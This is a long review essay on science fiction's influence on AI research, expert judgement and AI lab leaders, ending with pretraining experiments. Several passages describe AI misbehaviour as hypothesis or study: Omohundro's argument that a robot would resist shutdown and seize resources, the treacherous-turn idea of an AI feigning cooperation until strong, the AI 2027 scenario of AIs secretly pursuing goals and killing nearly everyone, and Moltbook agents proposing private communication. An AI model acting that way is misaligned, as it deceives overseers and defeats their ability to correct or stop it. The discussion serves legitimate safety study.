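When a research paper mentions science fiction, the fiction may have suggested the research idea or may only illustrate the subject. In 2008 Niklas Elmqvist and colleagues wrote that their method of folding the space on a computer screen, so that people can look at distant parts of it together, was inspired by the novel *Dune*, where starships travel by "folding space". A 2014 paper on partly automated cars mentioned KITT, the talking car in the television series *Knight Rider*, to say that driverless cars are no longer science fiction. KITT helps readers picture the subject, but the same research could have been done without it.

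Jordan and colleagues suspect that explicit mentions are only a fraction of science fiction's real influence, though they call this speculation. They also found that 37 of the 52 papers dated from 2010 or later. This may not mean that researchers had become more interested in science fiction, because the count is not adjusted for how many papers the conference published each year.

In *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*, Jordan (2019) made a larger count, using the digital library of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). In April 2019 the phrase "science fiction" appeared in 3,859 of the library's 4.85 million records, or less than 0.1 per cent. "Artificial intelligence" appeared in about 233,000. Jordan had access to 1,647 suitable papers and read a random 500 of them, published between 1948 and 2017. Of these, 380 used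 "science fiction" only once. Opinion pieces were the most common type, making up nearly a third of the sample.

| Why the paper mentioned science fiction | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something from fiction was becoming real | 135 | 27% |
| An idea had come from, or appeared in, fiction | 126 | 25% |
| Fiction was part of the study or its method, as in a test of film recommendations | 78 | 16% |
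| An idea was far-fetched or impossible | 70 | 14% |
| Other reasons, such as a title in the reference list | 91 | 18% |

Jordan adds up the first, second and fourth rows and concludes that 66 per cent of the papers used science fiction for inspiration or innovation. That figure is too high, because the fourth row consists of papers that used the phrase for things nobody can build. Many papers in the first row only announce that a technology has arrived, such as one stating that brain–computer interfaces are "no longer a realm of science fiction". Telling readers how far a field has come is no evidence that the idea came from a story.

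The second row is more promising, but it also includes papers that only note that fiction had the idea first. One paper on exoskeletons, powered frames that help people walk, traces the concept to early science fiction. A better example is Mair, a researcher who recalled discovering telepresence in the 1960s in James Blish's story "Bridge", in which a worker on one of Jupiter's moons builds a bridge on the planet by remote control. Mair later worked on telepresence himself.

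Even trained readers find these purposes hard to tell apart. A second person checked the coding of 125 papers, and Jordan measured the coders' agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the purpose of each mention was 0.65, rising to 0.8 when Jordan tried merging the seven categories into three broad groups. One of those groups combines ideas from fiction, ideas that are coming true and ideas that remain unreal, so the coders agreed less on the distinctions that matter most for influence.

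### Which stories the papers name

Asimov appeared in 28 papers in Jordan's sample, more than any other author, followed by Clarke in 19 and Gibson in 15. Vinge and Brunner appeared in five each. Ten papers named *Neuromancer*, more than any other novel, but 28 named *Star Trek* and 23 named the film of *2001*. Before 2000, papers referred to written stories and films about equally often. From 2000 to 2017, 105 papers named a film or television show and 67 named a written work.

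Group minds hardly appear in the 500 papers. HAL is in 11 of them, the Borg in two and Wintermute in one. Neither Stapledon nor Sturgeon is among the 14 authors named in the most papers. The list of common topics includes speech recognition, exoskeletons and Asimov's laws of robotics, but not superintelligence or machines that merge.

An author's rank depends on whether one counts papers or mentions. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who also wrote some fiction, received 80 mentions, more than any author except Asimov, but they all came from three papers. The search would also miss a paper that names HAL without using the words "science fiction", or one that lists *Erewhon* only in its bibliography, as Turing's did in 1950.

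Jordan also describes an earlier study, with Mubin and others, that searched the Association for Computing Machinery's library for fictional robots by name and found 18. Researchers mostly used the robots to explain concepts to readers, and opinion and philosophy papers mentioned them most.

Fiction is mentioned much more often in academic writing about whether machines could have rights. For *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) searched 270 publications on the subject and found "science fiction" in 37 per cent of them, "Asimov" in 26 per cent and "Terminator" in 7 per cent. Harris did not check the results by hand, so a few may refer to something else. The comparison with the IEEE library is also uneven, because Harris chose publications on a theme that fiction writers had explored since Karel Čapek's 1921 play about a robot rebellion.

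Most of these publications use *Star Trek* or *The Terminator* only as a familiar example, but some writers rely more on fiction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam began a 1964 paper on robots by noting that, at least in science fiction, a robot can be conscious and have feelings. Putnam had no conscious robot to examine, but he could ask what people would say about one, and science fiction had already made that question easy to understand.

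### Herbert Simon's library

Counts of science fiction miss other kinds of literature. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) studied the reading of Herbert Simon, who helped found AI research. Wiscomb compared about 37,000 documents from Simon's papers with some 450 books from his library, using computer searches to find passages worth reading closely.

Simon read, loved and translated Greek and Roman tragedies. Wiscomb uses these plays to interpret Simon's first book, *Administrative Behavior* (1947), which is about how people in organisations make decisions when they cannot know or work out everything. Wiscomb argues that Simon carried this picture of a person over into the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. Wiscomb also describes a conversation in which Simon sought a theory of free will from the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges.

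Letters, translations and books are more reliable than distant memories because they can show what Simon knew and often when he knew it. His conversation with Borges took place in 1970, so it cannot have influenced the Logic Theorist. Tragedy's influence on his theory of decisions is harder to establish, because the argument depends on Wiscomb's reading of the texts and Simon could also draw on his training in political science. Still, Simon's case and the interviewees who mentioned Christie and Flaubert suggest that researchers who look only at science fiction will miss part of what literature contributed.

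### Would they have become researchers anyway?

Surveys in other sciences have produced much higher figures for science fiction's influence on people's lives than the computing studies have for its influence on ideas. For *Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations*, Stanway (2022) put up a poster at a conference and asked astronomers to place a sticker on a chart. One axis ran from loathing science fiction to loving it, and the other from indifference to feeling that it had influenced their "career or life choices". Of the 239 who responded, 93 per cent expressed an interest in science fiction and 69 per cent reported that it had influenced them.

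But the poster was about science fiction, so fans were more likely to stop, and respondents could see where earlier visitors had put their stickers. The conference had 643 in-person attendees. If each respondent used one sticker, the true share of those attendees who had felt any influence could be anywhere from about 26 per cent, if nobody else had felt it, to 88 per cent, if everybody else had.

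Survey results also depend on the question asked. Stanway cites a 2019 survey by Lindy Orthia of people interested in both science and *Doctor Who*, in which at least three-quarters of those who answered said the programme had not affected their education or career. Orthia asked about one series, and only about a third of the sample worked in science, whereas Stanway asked professional astronomers about all science fiction and any choice in life.

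None of these figures comes with a comparison group. If 90 per cent of AI researchers read science fiction as teenagers, but so did 90 per cent of their classmates who became accountants, the reading would not explain why the researchers chose AI. The cause may also run the other way, since a child who already likes machines is more likely to pick up a book about robots. Several astronomers at Stanway's university said that their interest in science came first.

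Memory adds another difficulty. For *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, Fleischmann and Templeton recorded fourteen oral histories at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Science fiction was one of ten kinds of influence on people's careers, along with the space programme, school, family, the job market and luck. They warn that it is often impossible to separate such influences decades later. An engineer who remembers both *Star Trek* and the Moon landings cannot know what would have happened with only one of them.

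Counting mentions of science fiction in papers doesn't rely on people's memories, as interviews do. But some papers mention it only as decoration, and others were influenced by it without mentioning it. Nobody knows which is more common, so the counts could overstate or understate its influence.

### A study that could separate the causes

None of these studies measured whether fiction changed what researchers believe about superintelligence or collective minds. Surveys of AI researchers' expectations don't cover the stories they have read. In 2023, for example, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about such things as when machines might outperform people at every task.

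To learn whether fiction leads people into AI, researchers would have to start studying them before they choose a career. They could ask several thousand first-year students in all subjects what they had read and watched, when they became interested in science and what their parents did for a living, then follow them for ten years. Comparing students with similar backgrounds but different reading habits would provide the missing comparison with non-readers, and participants would not have to recall their childhoods in middle age. Readers might still differ from non-readers in ways the questions did not cover.

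For beliefs, an experiment could avoid that problem. It would randomly assign researchers to three groups. The first would read a story about machines that merge, the second an essay making the same argument without characters or plot, and the third an unrelated story. A month later, everyone would estimate the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that separate AI systems will come to act as a single agent within twenty years. Any difference between the first two groups would be the effect of telling the idea as a story. If estimates typically vary by about 30 points from person to person, each group would need about 140 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. Finding no difference would not prove that fiction has no effect, because one short story is much less exposure than a childhood of reading.

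Jordan (2018), in *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research*, proposed interviewing researchers about why they do or do not refer to science fiction. Dated records would help check their answers. Many teams now write papers and programs with software that saves every change, so a historian could compare the date a draft first mentioned a novel with the date the team first wrote down the related idea.

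## Whether stories distort or improve judgement about AI

Experts who estimate the dangers of superintelligence have no past cases to consult, unlike a doctor who estimates a patient's chance of surviving an operation. They have to rely on arguments and on whatever comparisons come to mind, some of which come from fiction. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner thinks the shortage of real comparisons explains why even AI experts use vivid fictional catastrophes in their warnings.

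A story could change an expert's estimate even if the expert doesn't believe the story. It might make one outcome easier to picture than the alternatives, or supply details that make the outcome seem to follow naturally. It might also determine which question the expert considers first.

### Evidence that an author made up

The best-known warning that stories distort judgement about AI is *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the late 1990s. When he brought up advanced AI, people usually mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He objects that these stories, unlike a random sample of real cases, can't show even roughly how often something happens, because writers chose what happens in them. He quotes Bostrom's remark that a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct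 wouldn't be much fun to watch, though this may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots.

Even if readers allowed for writers' love of drama, stories would still distort their judgement about AI, because a novelist has to choose one outcome and describe it in detail. A forecaster can express uncertainty by giving one outcome a 30 per cent chance and another 45 per cent.

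Yudkowsky also objects that a story determines where a discussion starts. He calls the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so it takes 100 bits to single out one among 2^100, or about 10^30. Narrowing them to four already takes 98 bits, so somebody who begins by asking whether AI will put people in capsules has skipped nearly all the evidence needed to single out that possibility. The figure is illustrative, since nobody has counted the possible futures. Even people who answer "no" have spent their time on a war between humans and machines instead of considering what other kinds of mind people might build. Yudkowsky thinks the most damaging effect of relying on other writers' imaginations is that people stop using their own.

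Yudkowsky himself once made the mistake of treating fiction as fact. Somebody argued that Vinge did not expect brain–computer links to increase intelligence much, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in the novel *Marooned in Realtime*, did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character. The portrayal could be weak evidence of what Vinge expected, but Vinge might have made the character less powerful to help the plot.

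Yudkowsky points out that people who saw the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. He thinks they treat the war as if it had happened on another planet and might or might not happen here. This is plausible, but his evidence is anecdotal. He also says that glimpsing a single word can strongly influence people's estimates of probability, but other researchers have since repeated many well-known experiments on this kind of "priming" and failed to get the same results.

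### Why a detailed scenario can seem likelier

The evidence about the effect of detail is better. Adding an event to a scenario can never make it more probable, because two things can't both happen more often than either one does. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether people's estimates follow this rule. Their subjects included 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts.

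One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations, both in that year. The average estimate, calculated to limit the effect of a few very high answers, was 0.14 per cent for the first group and 0.47 per cent for the second. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, and the whole sequence seemed more than three times as likely as the break alone.

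Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation to 171 students, who ranked four possible conclusions from most likely (1) to least likely (4). "Mr. P. killed one of his employees" had an average rank of 3.17. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, the average was 2.90. Students judged the longer statement more likely, although it excludes killings for any other reason. Ellison's AM exterminates humanity out of hatred for the people who made it. Readers may find this more believable than extermination with no stated motive, but it cannot be more probable.

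The error can grow as a plot gets longer. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about an 11 per cent chance of happening (0.8¹⁰). A reader who finds every step convincing could easily put the chance much higher.

The wording of a question greatly affects how often people judge a combination of conditions to be more common than one of them alone. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, 65 per cent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When students were asked for a number of men out of 100 instead, only 25 per cent made this mistake. The figure fell to 11 per cent among students who first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Someone judging a scenario about AI could likewise imagine 100 possible futures and estimate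 how many still match the scenario after each step.

Imagining an outcome can, on its own, make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Asking students to explain the result as well made no further difference, which suggests that the effect depended on how easily they could picture it. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but did not change their predictions of the team's record. Szpunar and Schacter (2012) describe similar findings for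 people who imagined committing a crime, winning a prize or catching a disease.

### False beliefs from fiction

Readers can also come to believe specific claims they read in a story. In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013), 28 students read a 19-page story whose characters made true and false claims about everyday topics, such as whether seat belts save lives. The students later judged whether statements on the same topics were true in real life. They were wrong 29.4 per cent of the time on topics where the story had been false, and 14.5 per cent where it had been true. Another 28 students, who read an unrelated story, were also wrong 14.5 per cent of the time, so the false claims doubled the errors and the true claims did not reduce them.

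A general warning doesn't seem to prevent this. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), students who knew that the stories contained errors relied on those errors just as much. Pressing a key whenever they noticed an error helped only partly. Rapp and colleagues had more success when they asked students to correct the story in pencil as they read. The gap between the two error rates shrank from 14.9 percentage points to 4.4, even though the students corrected only about half of the false claims. This evidence suggests that experts who remind themselves that *The Terminator* is only a film may still be influenced by it. Writing down what the film assumes about machines and checking each assumption would be better.

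Science fiction may be less misleading than other fiction. In *Amazing Stories*, Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014) found that readers used less misinformation from unrealistic stories than from realistic ones. The narrator's reliability also made a difference in the first experiment of *Credible narrators and misinformed readers* (2023), where 72 students repeated 41 per cent of the false facts they read from a reliable narrator and 32 per cent of those from an unreliable one. So a realistic story told by somebody who seems to know the subject may mislead most. However, the narrators were characters, so the result does not show whether readers trust an author with scientific training, such as Clarke, more than other authors.

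Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) conclude in their review, *Memory of Fictional Information*, that people usually keep fact and fiction apart in memory, but that fiction can still influence their beliefs about the real world. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI experts, because most of the experiments reviewed tested students soon after they had read a story. Experts know more about their subject, which should protect them, but they cannot look up what a superintelligence would want the way a student can look up whether seat belts save lives.

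### Hopes and fears in 300 works

If stories affect expectations, it matters what they have in common. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge published a survey of about 300 fiction and non-fiction works on intelligent machines, mostly from the English-speaking West in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. The last column lists stories that fit each pair, though Cave and Dihal did not necessarily choose them.

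| Hope | Matching fear | A story that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | Rucker, *Software* |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: having no purpose | Williamson, "With Folded Hands" |
| Gratification: machines fulfil every desire | Alienation: people no longer need each other | Forster, "The Machine Stops" |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn on their makers | Jones, *Colossus* |

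Each hope turns into its matching fear when people lose control of the machines. The governments in *Colossus* want machines that give them power over their enemies, but that power becomes frightening once the machines hold it. The categories describe what people want from machines, not how the machines work. Group minds have no category of their own, so the Borg would have to go under inhumanity or uprising.

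Cave and Dihal argue that such expectations, even when they have little to do with the real technology, could affect how people develop, use and regulate AI. With Kate Coughlan, they surveyed 1,078 people in Britain about the eight hopes and fears. Only two, easier lives and longer lives, made people more excited than worried. The survey did not establish that stories caused the worries. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that researchers still know relatively little about whether stories about AI influence public opinion.

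### Four assumptions about machine minds

Stories about machine minds often assume that a machine has a single self, that it wants to rule or resents its makers, that a collective is united, and that everything changes in one night. Each assumption has exceptions. For example, Gibson's Wintermute has no settled personality, and Williamson's humanoids resent nobody. AI researchers have found reasons to reject all four assumptions.

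The idea of a single self fits language models poorly. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued that a chatbot is better understood as playing a role, and that the same model can play many roles. The engineer Eric Drexler had raised a different objection in 2019. He expected companies to build many AI services, each for a limited task, which together could do anything a superintelligence could without any one of them having goals for the whole world. His argument is weaker for agents that carry out long projects by themselves, because customers want one system that can do the whole job.

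Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) gave the best-known argument against machine resentment in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They dismiss a robot rebellion as "the stuff of science fiction", because resentment of low status belongs to primates. They think the real danger is indifference. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, so a superintelligent machine might take those that people need to live, without wishing anyone harm. It might also act kindly until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, because people might otherwise destroy it before it reached its goal.

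*Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, copy itself and seize resources unless its designers took special care. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who also reject the idea of a rebellious robot, argued in 2019 that evolution gave people a drive to survive and dominate, but that engineers have no need to build one into a machine. Omohundro's argument doesn't require such a drive, because a robot can't win at chess if it is switched off. The disagreement is therefore about whether real systems will pursue their goals that single-mindedly, and whether designers can prevent it.

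In the lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Yorick Wilks, a veteran researcher on computers and language, asks why a superintelligence would keep a fixed goal when people change theirs. Yudkowsky and colleagues had already offered an answer based on an imagined case. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. A machine that judged every change to itself by its present goals would refuse to change those goals for the same reason. But this applies only to a machine with consistent goals and the ability to predict the effects of a change. People often have neither, which may be why their goals drift.

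The experiments on teams of AI agents give good reason to doubt that a collective would be united, since even copies of one model got in each other's way. But a divided collective could still be dangerous. In 2021 Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with each other ever faster and gradually use up resources that people need. No machine plans this outcome, and there is no leader for a hero to destroy.

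Researchers disagree most about the speed of change. Clarke's telephone network takes over in less than two hours. Yudkowsky and colleagues kept something of this idea, since they thought an intelligence explosion might be too fast for policymakers to respond. By the time anyone wrote the necessary software, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. They also recognised that the easiest improvements might come first and leave only harder ones. Bostrom later expressed this conflict as an equation:

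rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. Suppose the machine does the work itself, so that the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If improvement stays equally hard, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel, and intelligence increases by the same amount each year. Wilks calls the equation decorative, which is fair in that nobody knows how to measure either quantity, but it does clarify what the two sides disagree about.

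In 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, argued that the change would be more gradual. He reasoned that because many people would be trying to build a machine that could transform the world, somebody would build a slightly worse one first, and it would already have large effects. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He called this a "slow takeoff", although at recent rates of growth world output takes more than twenty years to double.

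### The charge that superintelligence is science fiction

Wilks makes the opposite complaint to Yudkowsky's. He thinks science fiction helped revive the idea of superintelligence, and calls Bostrom's 2014 book "much more akin to science fiction" than to technical work or philosophy. He recommends asking whether the author of any frightening article about AI has hands-on experience of the technology.

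Bostrom predicts that an AI might cooperate while it is weak, then strike without warning once it is strong enough and become the only power in the world. Wilks finds it hard not to see HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, behind this prediction. His main evidence is the resemblance, as he describes HAL as a lone machine with a fixed goal that its crew did not know about. But he concedes that Bostrom mentions no fiction in the passage. The parallel is also loose, because HAL has a twin on Earth that disagrees with it about whether a part is faulty. Bostrom, for his part, devotes a chapter to futures with many competing AIs, so he does not treat a single ruler as certain.

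Even if Bostrom got the idea from HAL, that would not make it false. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and chemists accepted the structure because it explained their results. People can also examine the premises of the argument about resources without knowing who first thought of them. Wilks does this when he questions fixed goals, and those objections are stronger than his comparison with HAL. He still thinks AI could do harm, and quotes Edward Geist's warning that it could make familiar threats, such as nuclear war, faster, cheaper and more deadly.

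An idea's origin affects how much weight expert agreement deserves. If a hundred researchers find an AI takeover plausible partly because they all saw the same films, their errors are related, and their agreement may count as only a few independent opinions. The same applies to researchers who dismiss the idea because it reminds them of those films. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of new technology, recalls that at first "every article" about the institute's work on AI risk had a Terminator in it.

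### What a story can show

A story can show that a rule has a gap, though not how often something happens. Williamson's humanoids, for example, obey an order to protect people and leave them with almost nothing they are allowed to do. One coherent counterexample, even an invented one, is enough to refute the claim that a rule is always safe, provided the events could follow from the rule. Brown's "Answer" shows nothing about what computers can do, because its ending depends on unexplained lightning.

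In *Storylistening* (2021), Sarah Dillon and Claire Craig argue more broadly that governments should take stories seriously as evidence, alongside scientific evidence, without having to believe them. Stories can offer different points of view, hold groups together, help people anticipate the future and serve as models. An economist's model leaves out most of the economy so that people can see how a few parts affect each other, and a novel can do the same for a society with intelligent machines. Several of the AI researchers Dillon interviewed about their reading used fiction in this way to think about ethics or possible futures.

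This defence is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning as long as readers treat a story like any other model, by asking what it assumes and what would happen if the assumptions changed. Comparing several stories helps. Williamson and Asimov both imagined machines that manage human life for people's own good, but Williamson's readers recoil from the result, while Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" presents it with some approval. Readers who compare the two still have to decide for themselves how much freedom they would give up for safety.

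Fiction may also have kept the subject alive when most researchers avoided it. Good remarked in 1965 that people rarely discussed ultraintelligent machines outside science fiction. According to Wilks, the AI pioneer Seymour Papert spoke of a "superhuman-human fallacy" and held that the field should model ordinary human abilities, not superhuman ones. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers found that academics had largely neglected the intelligence explosion, and suggested that its speculative flavour had put them off. Novelists wrote about superhuman machines throughout this period, but the association with novels may also have made the subject seem less respectable. Nobody has shown which effect was larger.

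Some people use fiction deliberately to improve judgement about technology. Malizia (2019), a professor of design, recommends stories to people who build new technology, because companies tend to present only the benefits. One of his examples is *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film by academics and activists in which swarms of tiny drones kill people for their political beliefs. Yudkowsky himself spent five years writing a popular Harry Potter novel to teach readers how to reason about evidence. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes experiments on how people behave with technologies that do not exist yet. Its methods include immersive simulations, because people's guesses about how they would act in an imagined world may be wrong.

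## What AI laboratories and forecasters say now

The heads of several leading AI companies talk openly about science fiction, and some recent forecasts resemble old novels about rival computers. The table lists the main cases, with a grade for the evidence linking each one to fiction.

| Case | Fiction involved | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk's "neural lace" and his implant company, Neuralink | Iain M. Banks's Culture novels | Borrowed name, plus an inspiration Musk recalled later |
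| Sam Altman's essay "The Merge" and the company Merge Labs | None named | Resemblance |
| Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" | Banks's *The Player of Games* | Citation, to illustrate a point about values |
| Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" | The film *Contact* | Citation and borrowed phrase |
| Demis Hassabis on life after human-level AI | The Culture novels | Recalled inspiration |
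| The forecast *AI 2027* | D. F. Jones's *Colossus* | Resemblance |
| Comments on the agent network Moltbook | Science fiction in general | Resemblance, pointed out by the commentators |

### Musk and the neural lace

Banks, a Scottish novelist, published the Culture novels between 1987 and 2012. The Culture is a rich and peaceful society run by AIs called Minds, each far more intelligent than any person. The Minds are separate individuals who argue with each other, so they are not a hive mind. Some people in the novels have a neural lace, a fine mesh that grows into the brain and can transmit thoughts or record the whole mind.

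Musk used the term "neural lace" at a conference in June 2016. According to Teslarati's *Elon Musk reveals details on Neuralink brain-computer with human housecat prevention plan*, he said that he didn't love the idea of being an AI's house cat, and that the best solution might be "to add an AI layer" to the brain. The Business Standard's *Culture* traces the term to Banks. Musk later told his biographer Walter Isaacson that when he first read Banks, it struck him that a neural lace might protect people from AI.

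Banks may therefore have given Musk a purpose for brain implants, but not a way to build them, since researchers had already been putting electrodes into the brains of paralysed people for more than a decade. Neuralink's device is much more limited than Banks's. In *The Merge*, Vance describes its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. In January 2024 a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement, and he can now move a computer cursor by thinking. The threads read signals from one small area and can't record his mind.

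Musk's reason for wanting the device has changed little. *Elon Musk Invented Neuralink Because He's Worried About a Terminator-Style Attack* (Shen, 2017) already gave fear of AI as his motive. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he says the long-term aim is a closer partnership between people and AI through faster communication. Without faster communication, he thinks, even a friendly AI would find talking to a person "like talking to a tree". The Culture novels give this plan little support, since people with a neural lace are still no match for the Minds. They live well, much as pets do, because the Minds are kind to them.

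### Altman's merge

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman, the head of OpenAI, argues that people will build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first. He expects conflict if people and machines then both want to be the dominant species, so he calls joining them into one team "probably our best-case scenario". He cites no story or author, but he says people used to call the merge "the singularity". Vinge popularised that word, and his 1993 paper also discussed linking people to computers.

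Altman uses "merge" loosely, to include electrodes in the brain but also becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", which would leave two separate decision-makers. He thinks the merge has already begun because phones and social media direct so much of what people do. But he adds that he became addicted to the internet and had to make a real effort to stop. This weakens his argument, because his close connection to a machine did not give him the same goals as the companies behind it.

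OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced support for a company that Altman co-founded "in a personal capacity" to pursue this idea by connecting brains and computers. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that the company raised $252 million. Its founders hope to add proteins to neurons to make their signals easier to detect, then read brain activity with ultrasound, but most of this technology does not exist yet.

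The founders' stated reasons come from AI and neuroscience. Alex Blania became convinced that people would need such a device to make good use of very capable AI. Mikhail Shapiro had spent years developing ways to observe cells deep in the body with ultrasound. Core Memory mentions science fiction only for its warnings.

Altman still used the word in a later essay, writing that "the merge happens slowly" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). By May 2026 he was describing OpenAI's products as tools to "augment and elevate people". The Nation (2026) contrasts this tone with that of the 2017 essay.

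### Favourite novels and working ideas

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cites Banks in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), an essay on the good that AI could do. In Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, a man from the Culture defeats the emperor of a brutal society at the game it uses to choose its rulers. Amodei uses the plot to suggest that fairness and cooperation can win even under rules designed for ruthless people, though a fictional plot only illustrates this hope and is not evidence for it.

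In the same essay, Amodei warns that a "sci-fi" tone makes people take claims about AI less seriously. The essay's best-known idea, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", is close to Bostrom's collective superintelligence. The "country" would be made of millions of copies of one model that can work alone or together. Amodei bases this on computing power, since the computers needed to train a large model can later run a great many copies of it, and he cites no story as a source.

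"The Adolescence of Technology" (2026), Amodei's essay on the dangers of AI, takes its title from a scene in *Contact*, the film of Carl Sagan's novel. An astronomer is asked what question she would put to an alien civilisation, and she says she would ask how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei uses the scene as a metaphor for the present, but his discussion of particular risks does not depend on it.

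Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said in interviews that Banks's Culture novels were formative for him and show a hopeful future after human-level AI. He read them as a young man designing computer games. His remarks are evidence of what he hopes AI will lead to, but he has not traced any of DeepMind's methods to the novels.

Other examples show only what executives like to read. Nautilus reports that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, also cites the Culture novels, and that Musk named three of SpaceX's landing ships after Banks's starships. Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described, although a society like the Culture would have no billionaires. The novelist N. K. Jemisin told the magazine she doubts that science fiction influences technology billionaires at all, and thinks they claim it does because it makes them seem smart. Her view is too broad in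 Musk's case, since he took a name from Banks, but it is a good reason to look for evidence beyond favourite books.

### Two AIs design a third

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs secretly pursue their own goals while negotiating a peace treaty for their governments. They agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which enforces the treaty and eventually kills nearly everyone.

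This resembles *Colossus*, where two rival defence computers share information until they act as one, but the AIs in the forecast join because they want different things and need a bargain that neither can break. Suppose each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the world's resources. Fighting would give each AI an average of 40 per cent of the original resources (0.5 × 80), while a successor that divided everything equally would give each 50 per cent. If both can inspect the successor's design, neither has to trust the other's promises.

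The two AIs could give their successor a combined goal:

joint goal = w × first AI's goal + (1 − w) × second AI's goal

The weight w, between 0 and 1, would depend on how strong the first AI's bargaining position was. Wei Dai and others had discussed mergers of this kind on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, long before 2025. Those discussions are a more likely source of the idea than Jones's novel, which has no such bargain. The argument also assumes that an AI can read another's goals from its design, which nobody can yet do reliably with a neural network.

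### Agents that talk like science fiction

Moltbook's agents rarely managed to solve problems together, but they attracted attention when the site opened in January 2026 because some wrote about whether they were conscious and others proposed ways to talk in private. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called this the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent" thing he had seen recently. The programmer Simon Willison thought the agents were acting out science fiction scenes from their training data.

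Karpathy described how the network looked, and Willison proposed a cause. People could also tell their agents what to post, so a striking message might have come from an agent's owner. But researchers can test Willison's explanation on other models by changing their training texts.

### Stories as training data

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text of every kind, including novels about murderous computers. Developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. If most of the AIs in the pretraining text behave badly, a model that is told it is an AI may behave badly too. In 2025 the researcher Alex Turner called this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. A *misaligned* model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them. Amodei raises the same worry in "The Adolescence of Technology".

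Experiments on this idea concern models, so they can't show whether the same stories influenced the researchers who build them.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. It compared several models of 6.9 billion weights that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including mentions of villains such as HAL. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus millions of computer-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total. In one model's documents AIs behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

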